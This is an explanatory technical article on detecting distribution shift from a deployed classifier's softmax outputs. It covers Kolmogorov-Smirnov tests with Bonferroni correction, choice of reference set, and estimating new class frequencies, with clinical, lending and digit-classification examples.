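# Detecting distribution shift from a deployed classifier's softmax outputs

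## Background: distribution shift and how to test for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to validate a model and the data it now receives. A classifier that was right 95% of the time in validation may do much worse after such a shift, even though the format of its answers stays the same. Black box shift detection (BBSD) is a statistical test for distribution shift that compares the classifier's outputs on trusted past data with its outputs on new data. It needs no labels (correct answers) for the new data.

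*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with an imaginary clinic. In August a team trains a classifier to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, using data from the previous year in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the classifier flags roughly 0.1% of the clinic's patients. Then in January it flags 5% of the past week's patients. Nobody has altered the classifier, so, chance aside, the incoming X-rays must differ from the earlier ones.

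How they differ is still unknown. A pneumonia outbreak would explain the jump, but so would a new X-ray machine whose images the classifier misreads. Even if there is an outbreak, the true rate may not be 5%. Lipton and colleagues suspect it would be higher, since a classifier trained while the disease was rare should tend to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases. Confirmed diagnoses would settle the matter, but the clinic does not have them yet in January.

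### Plenty of outputs, few labels

What the clinic does have is the classifier's output for every patient. A neural network that sorts inputs into k classes typically ends by computing one raw score per class, z_1 to z_k. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

softmax output for class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

If a classifier gives "healthy" a score of 2 and "pneumonia" a score of −1, the softmax output is about (0.95, 0.05). The hard prediction is the class with the highest number, here "healthy". People usually read the softmax output as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 95% of patients with this output are healthy. A classifier is well calibrated if its softmax outputs match the actual frequencies of the classes, and many classifiers are not.

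Labels are much harder to obtain. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe them as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a clinical model is in use. They also cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

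In lending, the label is whether the borrower defaulted, which the bank learns only after the loan has run for a while. Hofer and Krempl (2017), in *Predicting and Monitoring Changes in Scoring Data*, call this delay "verification latency" and ask whether a lender can wait that long. In other applications, labelling everything takes too much work. Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany (2013), in *Drift Detection using Uncertainty Distribution Divergence*, give the example of a program that sorts a continuous stream of news articles into categories. No expert could reasonably label them all, so only the articles that someone decides to check have labels. In some applications, the labels never arrive. Souza, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Classification of Evolving Data Streams with Infinitely Delayed Labels*, say the reasons include cost, dependence on an expert and limits on data transmission.

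### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

In this section, x is an input, y is its label, p is the source distribution (on which the developers validated the model), and q is the target distribution (from which the model's inputs now come). In the broadest sense, distribution shift means that q(x, y) differs from p(x, y). Little follows from this definition alone, because inputs and labels could have changed in any way, so researchers usually assume that one part of the distribution stays fixed while another changes.

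Under **label shift** the class frequencies change while the inputs within each class keep their distribution:

q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y)

Dolin and colleagues use seasonal flu as an example. More people have flu in winter, but a winter case looks like a summer case. Medical papers often call this prevalence shift.

Under **covariate shift** the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input does not:

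q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x)

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a model that was trained on elderly patients and is now used on younger ones. The mix of patients has changed, but the probability of each diagnosis given a patient's findings has not.

Under **concept shift**, the probability of a label given the input changes. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the diagnosis doctors make from the same findings. In their definition, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so nothing computed from the inputs alone, including the softmax outputs, can reveal the change. Lindstrom and colleagues make the same point with an email user who decides that a newsletter is now spam. The classifier's output for the newsletter stays the same because the newsletter hasn't changed.

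Label shift and covariate shift are easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead to wrong predictions. Lipton and colleagues consider predicting pneumonia when the only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.8%. When 5% have it, the probability is about 30%. This is label shift because the disease produces the same symptoms as before, but p(y | x) has risen almost fortyfold. Someone who saw more coughing and assumed covariate shift would keep using 0.8%.

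The direction of cause and effect is a rough guide to which assumption fits. Following earlier work by Schölkopf and others, Lipton and colleagues pair label shift with tasks where the model infers a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis, and covariate shift with tasks where it predicts an effect from its causes. Real data seldom fit this division neatly. For example, a hospital in an outbreak may also be admitting younger patients and using a second scanner.

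The terminology also varies. Researchers who study data streams tend to say "drift", and Lindstrom and colleagues use "concept drift" for a change in the inputs, a change in p(y | x), or both.

### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test checks whether two samples plausibly came from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did. The test summarizes the difference between the samples as one number, the test statistic, and computes the probability of getting a value at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. This probability is the p-value. The test reports a shift when the p-value falls below a significance level the user chose beforehand, commonly 0.05.

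Such a test can report a shift when there is none, or miss a real one. The probability of the first error is the false alarm rate, or Type I error rate, and in a valid test it is at most the significance level. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real shift.

Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients a week and expects one flagged patient at the old rate. If nothing has changed, it will still get three or more in about 8% of weeks and four or more in about 2%, so a test with a significance level of 0.05 should raise an alarm at four or more. If the rate of flagged patients triples to 0.3%, this rule raises an alarm in only about 35% of weeks. At January's rate of 5%, it raises one practically every week. More data make the test much more sensitive. Over 10,000 patients, the corresponding rule raises an alarm at 16 or more flagged patients and detects the tripled rate more than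 99% of the time.

For simplicity, the example treats the old rate of 0.1% as exactly known. In practice the clinic would estimate it from a reference set, which is source data held out from training. This estimate also has sampling error, and a two-sample test accounts for the error in both the reference set and the new data.

Lowering the significance level reduces false alarms but also reduces power. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that there is a 99% probability that a shift has occurred, and it does not measure the size of the shift. When the sample is small, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that there is no shift, as the 35% above shows. When the sample is very large, the test will detect differences too small to matter.

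General-purpose two-sample tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, which is a problem for testing X-rays directly because each one consists of many thousands of pixel values. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore first reduces each input to a short list of numbers and tests those. The deployed classifier already produces such a list in its softmax outputs.

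### Groups of inputs and single inputs

A shift test evaluates a group of inputs as a whole. For example, a classifier's softmax outputs might favour pneumonia for one patient in a thousand in August and fifty in a thousand in January. Each of the fifty January X-rays could have come from the August data, and the shift is only in how often such X-rays occur.

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a single input, such as a photograph of a cat in the X-ray queue, is so unlike the training data that the model's answer shouldn't be trusted. Several of these methods also use the softmax output, so they are easy to confuse with BBSD. A well-known one, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, flags an input as suspect when its highest class probability is below a threshold. Such a detector might well flag nothing in the January clinic, because the new pneumonia cases during an outbreak can be typical ones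 that the classifier identifies with high confidence.

Conversely, a single input can be anomalous without a detectable shift in the data. One unreadable scan among a thousand good ones barely changes the distribution of outputs, so a shift test will miss it, though it may matter more to that patient than any shift. Guan and colleagues use "soft failure" for performance that erodes as the data change and "hard failure" for a sudden error caused by a single anomalous input, and they want monitoring to cover both. Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests cannot decide whether a given input is in or out of distribution. They note that with a group of one, the task becomes anomaly detection, which has its own methods.

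### Where the idea came from

Banks were monitoring their models' outputs long before the term "black box shift detection" existed. A credit scorecard gives each applicant a score, and a bank can compare this month's scores with those from when it built the scorecard, without waiting to see who defaults. Regulation also encourages this. Taplin and Hunt (2019) explain in *The Population Accuracy Index* that banks develop their risk models on historical data and have to monitor them afterwards.

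The standard tool is the population stability index (PSI), which Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace to a 1994 book by Lewis. The analyst sorts the scores into bands. If p_j is the share of borrowers in band j when the bank built the model and q_j the share now, then

PSI = sum over all bands of (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j)

Lewis proposed doing nothing when the PSI is below 0.10, investigating when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25. He did not frame this as a hypothesis test, and the thresholds ignore sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers in ten bands with no shift, the PSI still reached 0.25 about 24% of the time. With 500 borrowers and a moderate real shift, it did so in 0.03% of cases. The second result is weaker evidence against the threshold, because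 the simulated shift had a true value of 0.1 on the quantity that the PSI estimates, well under 0.25. But with a fixed threshold, the user still doesn't know the false alarm rate.

The pneumonia clinic example shows the same weakness. With "flagged" and "not flagged" as the two bands, the rise from 0.1% to 5% gives a PSI of about 0.19. This fiftyfold rise would count as something to look into, whether the clinic had seen a hundred patients or a million.

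Machine-learning researchers reached the idea by a different route. Lindstrom and colleagues recount that a 1995 text-classification system already estimated its own accuracy from its outputs, so that it could alert an expert when it had trouble classifying new documents. Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, used a method very close to the present one. She compared the class probabilities in a reference window with those in the current window and used statistical tests to flag a difference.

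Lindstrom and colleagues then built a system around such a signal. Their classifier sorted a stream of documents and gave each decision a confidence score. For every batch of 100 documents, they measured how far the histogram of scores diverged from that of a reference batch. When the divergence had exceeded a threshold in, for example, two of the last three batches, they obtained labels and retrained. On two collections of real email, this two-in-three rule raised average per-class accuracy from 72% to 88% and from 81% to 93%, compared with never updating the classifier. It needed labels for 42% and 24% of the messages. On one newsgroup collection it missed the change, which they attributed to too high a threshold. They had set the threshold one standard deviation above the average of five early batches, a rule of thumb much like Lewis's, with no guaranteed false alarm rate.

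In 2018, Lipton and colleagues named black box shift detection and proved when a test on a classifier's outputs is equivalent to a test for label shift. Epidemiologists had used a forerunner of the paper's method for estimating the new class frequencies as early as 1966.

Rabanser and colleagues tested more broadly for any kind of shift in the inputs. Their null hypothesis is that the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, p(x) = q(x). They ran BBSD on the full softmax output as well as on hard predictions, and in their experiments it worked surprisingly well even where the label shift assumption did not hold. Monitoring software has since adopted the softmax version. DataEval's documentation page *Drift Uncertainty* lists it among the built-in ways to reduce the data's dimensionality before a drift test, but cautions that it "focuses on label shift", whereas methods that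 don't use the classifier usually detect changes in the inputs.

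## The procedure, from reference set to alarm

In its standard form, BBSD runs one two-sample test per class on the softmax outputs and raises an alarm if any p-value is small enough. Rabanser and colleagues set out this version, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) applies it to X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. In the steps below, C is the number of classes and α is the false alarm rate the user accepts, usually 0.05.

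1. Freeze the classifier, along with the code that prepares its inputs.
2. Pass a reference set of n source inputs, held out from training, through the classifier. Store the C probabilities for each input.
3. Do the same with m new inputs.
4. For each class, compare the n reference probabilities for that class with the m new ones, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. This gives C p-values.
5. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/C.

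The user should choose α and m before looking at the new data, since trying several values until one gives an alarm raises the false alarm rate.

### The KS statistic

The KS test works on single numbers, which is why step 4 takes one class at a time. For a given class, let F_ref(t) be the share of reference inputs whose probability for that class is at most t, and F_new(t) the same share among the new inputs. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two:

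D = maximum over all t of |F_ref(t) − F_new(t)|

Suppose the reference probabilities for a class are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the new ones are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The shares change only at these values, so we just need to check the gap at each of them.

| t | F_ref(t) | F_new(t) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | **0.6** |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
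| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.6, at t = 0.3, where three of the five reference values lie at or below t and none of the new ones do.

A gap of 0.6 is weak evidence of a shift when each sample has only five values. Two samples of five from the same continuous distribution have a gap at least that large about 36% of the time. At a significance level of 0.05, samples this small count as different only if every value in one is larger than every value in the other (D = 1).

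For larger samples there is a good approximation to the p-value:

p ≈ 2 exp(−2 D² nm / (n + m))

Setting p equal to a chosen significance level a and solving for D gives the threshold that the gap must exceed. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, write it as

threshold = √(−½ ln(a/2)) × √((n + m) / (nm))

The formula contains only the significance level and the two sample sizes. It works for any continuous distribution because D depends only on the order of the values, not their spacing. This suits softmax outputs, which tend to crowd near 0 and 1. Unlike the population stability index, the KS test needs no bands, and its threshold falls as the samples grow.

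If many outputs are exactly equal, for example because the software rounds them to two decimals, the usual thresholds become conservative, so the test loses some power but does not produce extra false alarms. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018), which applies the KS test to the highest class probability alone, suggests breaking ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise.

### Correcting for several classes

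Ten independent tests, each at a significance level of 0.05, would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Softmax outputs are not independent because they sum to one, and how strongly they depend on each other varies with the classifier and the data.

The Bonferroni correction limits the false alarm rate however the outputs depend on each other. The probability that at least one of C events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if each of the C tests has a false alarm rate of at most α/C, the whole procedure has one of at most α. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction for this reason. They note that less conservative ways of combining p-values exist but typically require assumptions about the dependence.

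The price is a higher threshold for each class. Take a classifier for handwritten digits, with ten classes, 500 reference inputs, 500 new inputs and α = 0.05. Each class now has a significance level of 0.005, so

threshold = √(−½ ln 0.0025) × √(1000 / 250,000) ≈ 1.731 × 0.0632 ≈ 0.1095

With 500 reference inputs and 500 new ones, gaps come in steps of 0.002, so the smallest gap that raises an alarm is 0.110. The exact distribution of D gives the same threshold. For example, suppose 450 of the 500 reference images have a probability of at most 0.5 for "7". The test raises an alarm if at most 395 of the new images do. A difference of 55 images at any other probability, or for any other digit, would also raise an alarm.

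A single test at 0.05 would need a gap of only 0.086. A gap of 0.100 for "7" has a p-value of about 0.013, which would be significant alone but isn't low enough when it is the smallest of ten p-values. If the classifier recognises every 7 with near certainty and the share of 7s doubles from 10% to 20%, the expected gap is about 0.10, so even a doubling is borderline with 500 inputs on each side.

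With two classes the correction is unnecessary. In the pneumonia clinic, the probability of "healthy" is always one minus the probability of "pneumonia", so both KS tests give the same D, and the clinic can test either output alone at the full 0.05 level. With hundreds of classes the correction matters more, and other test statistics may be better.

### Choosing the reference set

The reference set must not contain training data. A neural network is usually more confident on the examples it was trained on than on new examples of the same kind. If the reference set consists of training data, the test may therefore raise an alarm even when new data comes from the same source.

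Sablayrolles and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared the highest class probability on training images with that on validation images, which came from the same collection process and had the same classes. The classifier gave most training images very high confidence, while its confidence on validation images was more spread out. The KS distance alone was enough to tell which of the two sets a sample of 500 images came from.

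Another of their experiments resembles using a badly chosen reference set. To test a way of catching competitors who inflate their benchmark scores by training on validation data, they trained two networks on the normal training set plus some of the validation images, then ran a KS test between the whole validation set and the test set. With 10 of the 50 validation images per class added to the training data, the p-value was below 0.0001 for both networks. With 5 per class it was 0.068 for one network and 0.014 for the other, and with 1 per class it was far from significant. If a fifth of the reference set is training data, that alone can therefore trigger an alarm. The validation set had 50,000 images, however, and with a few hundred it would take more contamination to trigger one.

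Augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that the network never sees quite the same one twice, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sablayrolles and colleagues also used the classifier's loss, which is low when the true class gets a high probability, to guess whether individual images were in the training set. For one network, the best cut-off was right 90.4% of the time without augmentation and 68.0% with random flips and crops. By their formula, this accuracy equals ½ + D/2, where D is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the loss on training and held-out images, so the gaps were about 0.81 and 0.36. These gaps suggest that the effect can be large, though they can't be compared directly with the threshold of 0.110, because the loss depends on the true label and BBSD treats each class separately.

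Lipton and colleagues allow some reuse of training data, but for a different task, estimating the new class frequencies. They say that using all the data both to train the classifier and to estimate these frequencies could be a useful heuristic, though it would introduce a small bias that they could not quantify. Given the ImageNet results, extending this to the alarm would be risky. Such reuse is often unnecessary for a classifier already in use. If its training data are old and separate, all the recent validated data can go into the reference set.

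Held-out data must also represent the conditions under which the team considers the model validated. Roschewitz and colleagues drew their reference sets from the validation split, while Sun and Lampert collect theirs when the system is installed on site, with a human expert there to confirm that conditions are normal. If the reference set comes from development, an alarm on the first day may show that the new site differs from the development data. A test that uses a reference set from the site only detects changes since installation, so someone must check separately that the model works there. Either kind of reference set should include the ordinary variation that the team is willing to ignore. If the clinic uses only August patients, a normal winter may set off the alarm.

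Roschewitz and colleagues used 2,000 reference images for chest X-rays and 1,000 for retinal photographs. In the ten-digit example, the formula gives a threshold of 0.110 with 500 reference inputs and about 0.087 with 2,000. Even an unlimited reference set would only lower it to 0.077, because the 500 new inputs still have their own sampling error. The user has to wait for more new data to get much below that.

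The KS test also assumes that the inputs are independent. Roschewitz and colleagues ran the procedure on batches without any shift and found false alarm rates close to 5% on most datasets, but somewhat higher on a mammography dataset. A likely reason is that each mammography exam contributes four images of the same patient. The task was to classify breast density, so the four outputs are probably similar, and 4,000 images carry less information than 4,000 independent ones. Roschewitz and colleagues instead attribute the higher rate to small test sets in a task with very unequal classes, but this is less likely because a valid threshold already allows for chance differences between small samples. They sampled whole exams, but this doesn't correct the KS p-values for the similarity between images if the test still counts every image separately. Averaging the four outputs of each exam and testing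 the averages would avoid the problem.

### What to store and what to keep fixed

The test needs only the reference outputs, which take up very little space (20,000 numbers for 2,000 inputs and ten classes). Sun and Lampert note that software can sort them once in advance, after which testing a batch takes very little computation compared with running the network. For very small devices, they mention data structures that summarise the reference distribution in a fixed amount of memory. The user can change α later without collecting the reference data again, since α affects only the threshold.

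The procedure doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, gradients or internal layers. Sun and Lampert made this a requirement because many users work with pretrained networks they can't modify, or with devices such as smart cameras that expose only their results. The standard version needs all C probabilities, however. If a service returns only the top class or its probability, the user can only test that value.

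The same classifier has to produce both sets of outputs. Sun and Lampert observe that a fixed network is a deterministic function, so inputs with the same distribution always give outputs with the same distribution. Testing the outputs therefore adds no false alarms of its own. This argument fails if the team installs a new model version in December and compares its January outputs with reference outputs from the old one. It also fails if someone rescales the probabilities to improve calibration or changes how the software resizes images. Any of these updates may cause an alarm even when the patients haven't changed.

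After any such change, the team should pass the reference inputs through the new version and store the new outputs, so the inputs are worth keeping too, where privacy rules permit. If the model has been retrained on data that include the old reference set, the team needs a new one.

The software company Seldon offers the procedure in its open-source library Alibi Detect. According to Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* documentation page, the library by default processes the reference data once, when the user sets up the detector, and stores the result. The defaults in *alibi_detect.cd.ks* include a significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction and a fixed reference set. Users can instead have the library update the reference set with recent inputs, which is risky here because a slow shift can then enter the reference set before any batch differs enough to raise an alarm.

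### Reading an alarm

An alarm is evidence that, for at least one class, the classifier's probabilities have a different distribution on the new data than on the reference data. Because the classifier is fixed, a change in the distribution of its outputs implies a change in the distribution of its inputs. Lipton and colleagues show that this holds for every kind of shift, even when the label shift assumption fails. The input distribution can also change without changing the output distribution, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that no shift has occurred.

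The alarm can still be false. When Lipton and colleagues ran their version of the test on handwritten digits that had not shifted, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. An alarm also doesn't show what kind of shift has occurred or whether accuracy has fallen.

The per-class results help an operator decide where to look first. Suppose the digit classifier raises an alarm with these results:

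- For "7", the gap is 0.14, the p-value is about 0.0001, and the new probabilities are higher.
- For "1", the gap is 0.09, the p-value is about 0.03, and the new probabilities are lower.
- For every other digit, the p-value is above 0.3.

The classifier evidently assigns a high probability for "7" to more of the new images, perhaps at the expense of "1". The operator could check whether these images really are 7s or whether, say, the new writers add a longer stroke to their 1s. If all ten classes had shifted and the highest probability for each image had generally fallen, it would be more natural to suspect a blurred scanner first. These patterns only suggest possible causes to check. Because the probabilities sum to one, a rise for one class forces a fall elsewhere, so several small p-values can have the same cause.

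Seldon's library can return the p-value and the KS statistic for every output. It also has a mode that reports drift separately for each output, without the Bonferroni correction. This mode is useful for examining a batch after an alarm, but using it to trigger alarms would bring back the higher false-alarm rate of running ten tests at 0.05.

Sun and Lampert also show the operator example images. They replace the confidence of each new image with the share of reference confidences below it. If nothing has changed, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal bins, find the fullest one and show a random selection of its images. With 500 new images and ten to display, there would be 50 bins, each expected to hold about ten images. If one bin holds 40, about 30 are surplus, so seven or eight of the ten examples should come from whatever caused the shift. The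 method cannot separate these from the expected images in the same bin. Rabanser and colleagues looked instead for the samples whose removal would raise the p-value most, but reported unremarkable results.

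## Why no labels are needed for the new data

The procedure does not need the correct labels for new inputs because a fixed classifier's outputs can change in distribution only if its inputs do. The reverse also holds under label shift, where a change in the class frequencies always changes the output distribution if the classifier tells the classes apart well enough. This reverse claim needs much stronger assumptions, which real data can violate.

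### A change in the outputs means a change in the inputs

Let f be the classifier and ŷ = f(x) its output for input x. For any set S of possible outputs, let f⁻¹(S) be the set of inputs that f maps into S. The output lies in S exactly when the input lies in f⁻¹(S), so

q(ŷ in S) = q(x in f⁻¹(S))

and the same equation holds for p. If the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, the right-hand sides are equal for every S, so the outputs have the same distribution too. Lipton and colleagues state this as their Proposition 5:

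P = Q ⟹ p(x) = q(x) ⟹ p(ŷ) = q(ŷ)

Here P and Q are the joint distributions of inputs and labels. The contrapositive of the proposition is that if the distribution of outputs differs between P and Q, so does the distribution of inputs. This holds even if f is inaccurate, uncalibrated, or has random weights. So if the output distribution really has changed, an alarm correctly indicates some shift.

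However, the proposition gives no reason to expect an alarm when the inputs shift. A classifier that answered "healthy" for every patient would satisfy it and never raise an alarm. An unchanged output distribution implies only that each group of inputs sharing an output has kept its total probability. The distribution of inputs within a group may have changed completely.

### Under label shift, the reverse holds too

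Now suppose that the shift is a label shift, so the inputs within each class keep their distribution. Lipton and colleagues observe that the prediction depends on the true class only through the input. Within each class, the predictions therefore keep their distribution as well:

q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y)

In the clinic, the classifier still flags the same share of pneumonia patients as before, and the same share of everyone else. Adding up over the classes gives the distribution of all predictions on the new data:

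q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The probabilities p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the confusion matrix M, with one row per predicted class and one column per true class. Writing the class frequencies and the prediction frequencies as vectors, we get q(ŷ) = M q(y) for the new data and p(ŷ) = M p(y) for the source data. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = M (q(y) − p(y))

If M is invertible, it maps only the zero vector to zero, so the predictions have the same distribution in source and target exactly when the classes have the same frequencies (Proposition 4 of Lipton and colleagues). Under label shift, only the class frequencies can change, so with enough data, a suitable test on the predictions will detect any such shift.

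### A worked example

Consider a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and 5% of everyone else (its false positive rate). The share of patients it flags is

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135

Some months later it flags 22%. If this is a label shift, the sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same as before, and only the prevalence π is unknown:

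0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.22

π = (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20

The prevalence has doubled, although the share of flagged patients has risen by only about 63%. Calculating this did not require diagnosing any of the new patients.

But the calculation depends on the two error rates staying fixed. If the prevalence were still 10% but a new X-ray machine made healthy lungs look more like diseased ones, the clinic would also flag 22% if the false positive rate rose to 0.13 / 0.90, or about 14.4%. Smaller increases in both prevalence and the false positive rate could also produce 22%.

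| Situation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| More pneumonia | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| More false positives | 10% | 90% | 14.4% | 22% |
| Some of both | 15% | 90% | 10% | 22% |

A rise from 135 flagged patients among 1,000 reference patients to 220 among 1,000 new ones has a p-value below one in a million. This is strong evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't distinguish between the three cases.

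The flagged share can rule out some explanations. Higher sensitivity alone cannot explain a share of 22%, because even 100% sensitivity would raise it only to 14.5%. If the error rates are fixed, the share must lie between 5% (nobody has pneumonia) and 90% (everybody does). If the clinic flagged 3% of a very large number of patients, the formula would give a negative prevalence, so label shift could not be the whole explanation.

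This ambiguity arose in 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns hospital staff about patients who may have sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its daily alerts in the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Alerts rose from 953 among 10,159 patients (9%) to 1,363 among 6,634 (21%). The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Losing only patients who would never have triggered an alert would have raised the share to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from about 400 additional alerts a day. The study did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so these alerts may have been correct, or COVID-19 may have triggered false alerts. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

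Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't remove the ambiguity in general, even if the analyst looks at the inputs themselves. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, construct two target distributions with the same inputs but different labels for some of them. No method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled new data can tell the two apart, however much data it has. Their result allows any kind of shift. They point out that an assumption such as label shift excludes many of the possible explanations and can make the answer unique. Methods that try to separate the causes also need assumptions about how the data can change.

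### From hard predictions to softmax outputs

The derivation so far used hard predictions, whereas the standard procedure tests softmax outputs. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that the same argument works for anything computed from the input. If z is the softmax output, then under label shift

q(z) = Σ_j q(y = j) p(z | y = j)

The distribution of the new outputs is thus a mixture of one distribution per class. Label shift changes the proportions of the mixture but not the distributions themselves. In the clinic, the predicted probability of pneumonia might be near 1 for most patients who have it and near 0 for most who don't. An outbreak increases the share of patients with pneumonia but doesn't change the distribution for either group.

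The mixture determines the class frequencies uniquely if the class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights allowed. For hard predictions, this is equivalent to the confusion matrix being invertible.

The standard procedure tests each class probability separately rather than testing the whole vector. In a soft confusion matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the average probability that the classifier gives class i on source inputs of class j. Multiplying this matrix by the new class frequencies gives the average softmax output on the new data. If the matrix is invertible, any change in class frequencies changes the average probability of at least one class. That probability's distribution has then changed too, so with enough data at least one of the KS tests will detect the change. The Bonferroni correction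 only increases the amount of data needed.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

The calculation that gave a prevalence of 20% also works for more than two classes. Lipton and colleagues call it black box shift estimation (BBSE). The user estimates the confusion matrix on labelled source data held out from training, counts how often the classifier predicts each class on the new data, and solves

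estimated q(y) = M⁻¹ × (observed frequencies of the predictions)

Dividing each class's estimated frequency by its source frequency gives a ratio, w_j = q(y = j) / p(y = j). The user can then retrain the classifier with each source example weighted by the ratio for its class. The estimates converge on the true values as the amount of data grows, provided that the shift is a label shift, the source data contain every class, and the matrix is invertible. The classifier does not need to be calibrated, because the matrix accounts for its errors.

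Epidemiologists call the two-class formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a rapid HIV test that 225 pregnant women took in East Africa. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on just 32 people, so even a very large number of new test results would have left most of the uncertainty.

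Ignoring this uncertainty can make later results unreliable. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, used estimated ratios to build sets of plausible labels that were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. With only 100 labelled source inputs and 100 new ones, the sets contained it less than 90% of the time. The method they propose instead finds every combination of ratios compatible with confidence intervals for the confusion matrix and the predictions.

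Li and colleagues describe the confusion matrix approach as the most widely adopted, because it works without calibration. It is not the most accurate, though. Garg and colleagues compared it with a likelihood method, which chooses the ratios w_j that maximise the average over new inputs of

log Σ_j f_j(x) w_j

where f_j(x) is the softmax probability for class j. On simulated data and two image collections, this method had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, provided that they calibrated the classifier first. Their explanation is that a matrix of hard predictions treats a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 alike. To check this, they gave the likelihood method only the information in the confusion matrix, and its advantage disappeared. Without calibration, according to earlier work that they cite, the likelihood method does worse than BBSE. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With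 Incremental Prior Update*, also ranks the calibrated likelihood method above confusion matrices and reports still better results with a new method.

These differences matter little for raising an alarm, since the test doesn't estimate class frequencies. They matter once an alarm has gone off and the team has reason to believe that label shift caused it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), for example, proposes a test for confirming a correction but recommends BBSE and related methods for measuring the size of the shift.

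### When a new class appears

Proposition 4 assumes that every class in the new data also occurs in the source data. A source class can be missing from the new data without causing problems, but a new class adds a column to the confusion matrix that has not been estimated.

Suppose that a new lung disease reaches the clinic in the example. Now 10% of patients have pneumonia, another 10% have the new disease, and the classifier flags 90% of each group. It flags 22% of patients overall, and BBSE again estimates a pneumonia prevalence of 20%. The alarm correctly signals a shift, but the estimate is twice the true value. If the classifier flagged only 13.5% of patients with the new disease, and they replaced the same fraction of patients with and without pneumonia, the overall share of flagged patients would not change. A test on hard predictions would then be no more likely to raise an alarm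 than if there were no shift.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses COVID-19 as an example of such a class and examines when the frequencies of the old classes and the new one can be worked out from unlabelled data. This is possible only if the old classes are distinguishable on some inputs that the new class never produces. That condition isn't sufficient, but either of two others is. The first is that each old class has some inputs that no other class produces, old or new. The second is that the new class shares no inputs with the old ones, and the old classes are linearly independent. A new disease whose X-rays can look like anything the clinic has seen before meets none of these conditions.

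### Classes that the classifier never predicts

A classifier may never predict one of the classes it was trained on. *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets* (Ber and Haramaty, 2020) gives the example of a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms. If a rare disease has the same symptoms as a common one, the common one always gets the higher probability. The rare disease's row in the hard confusion matrix then contains only zeros, so the matrix is singular (not invertible). Some change in the class frequencies will therefore leave the proportions of the hard predictions unchanged.

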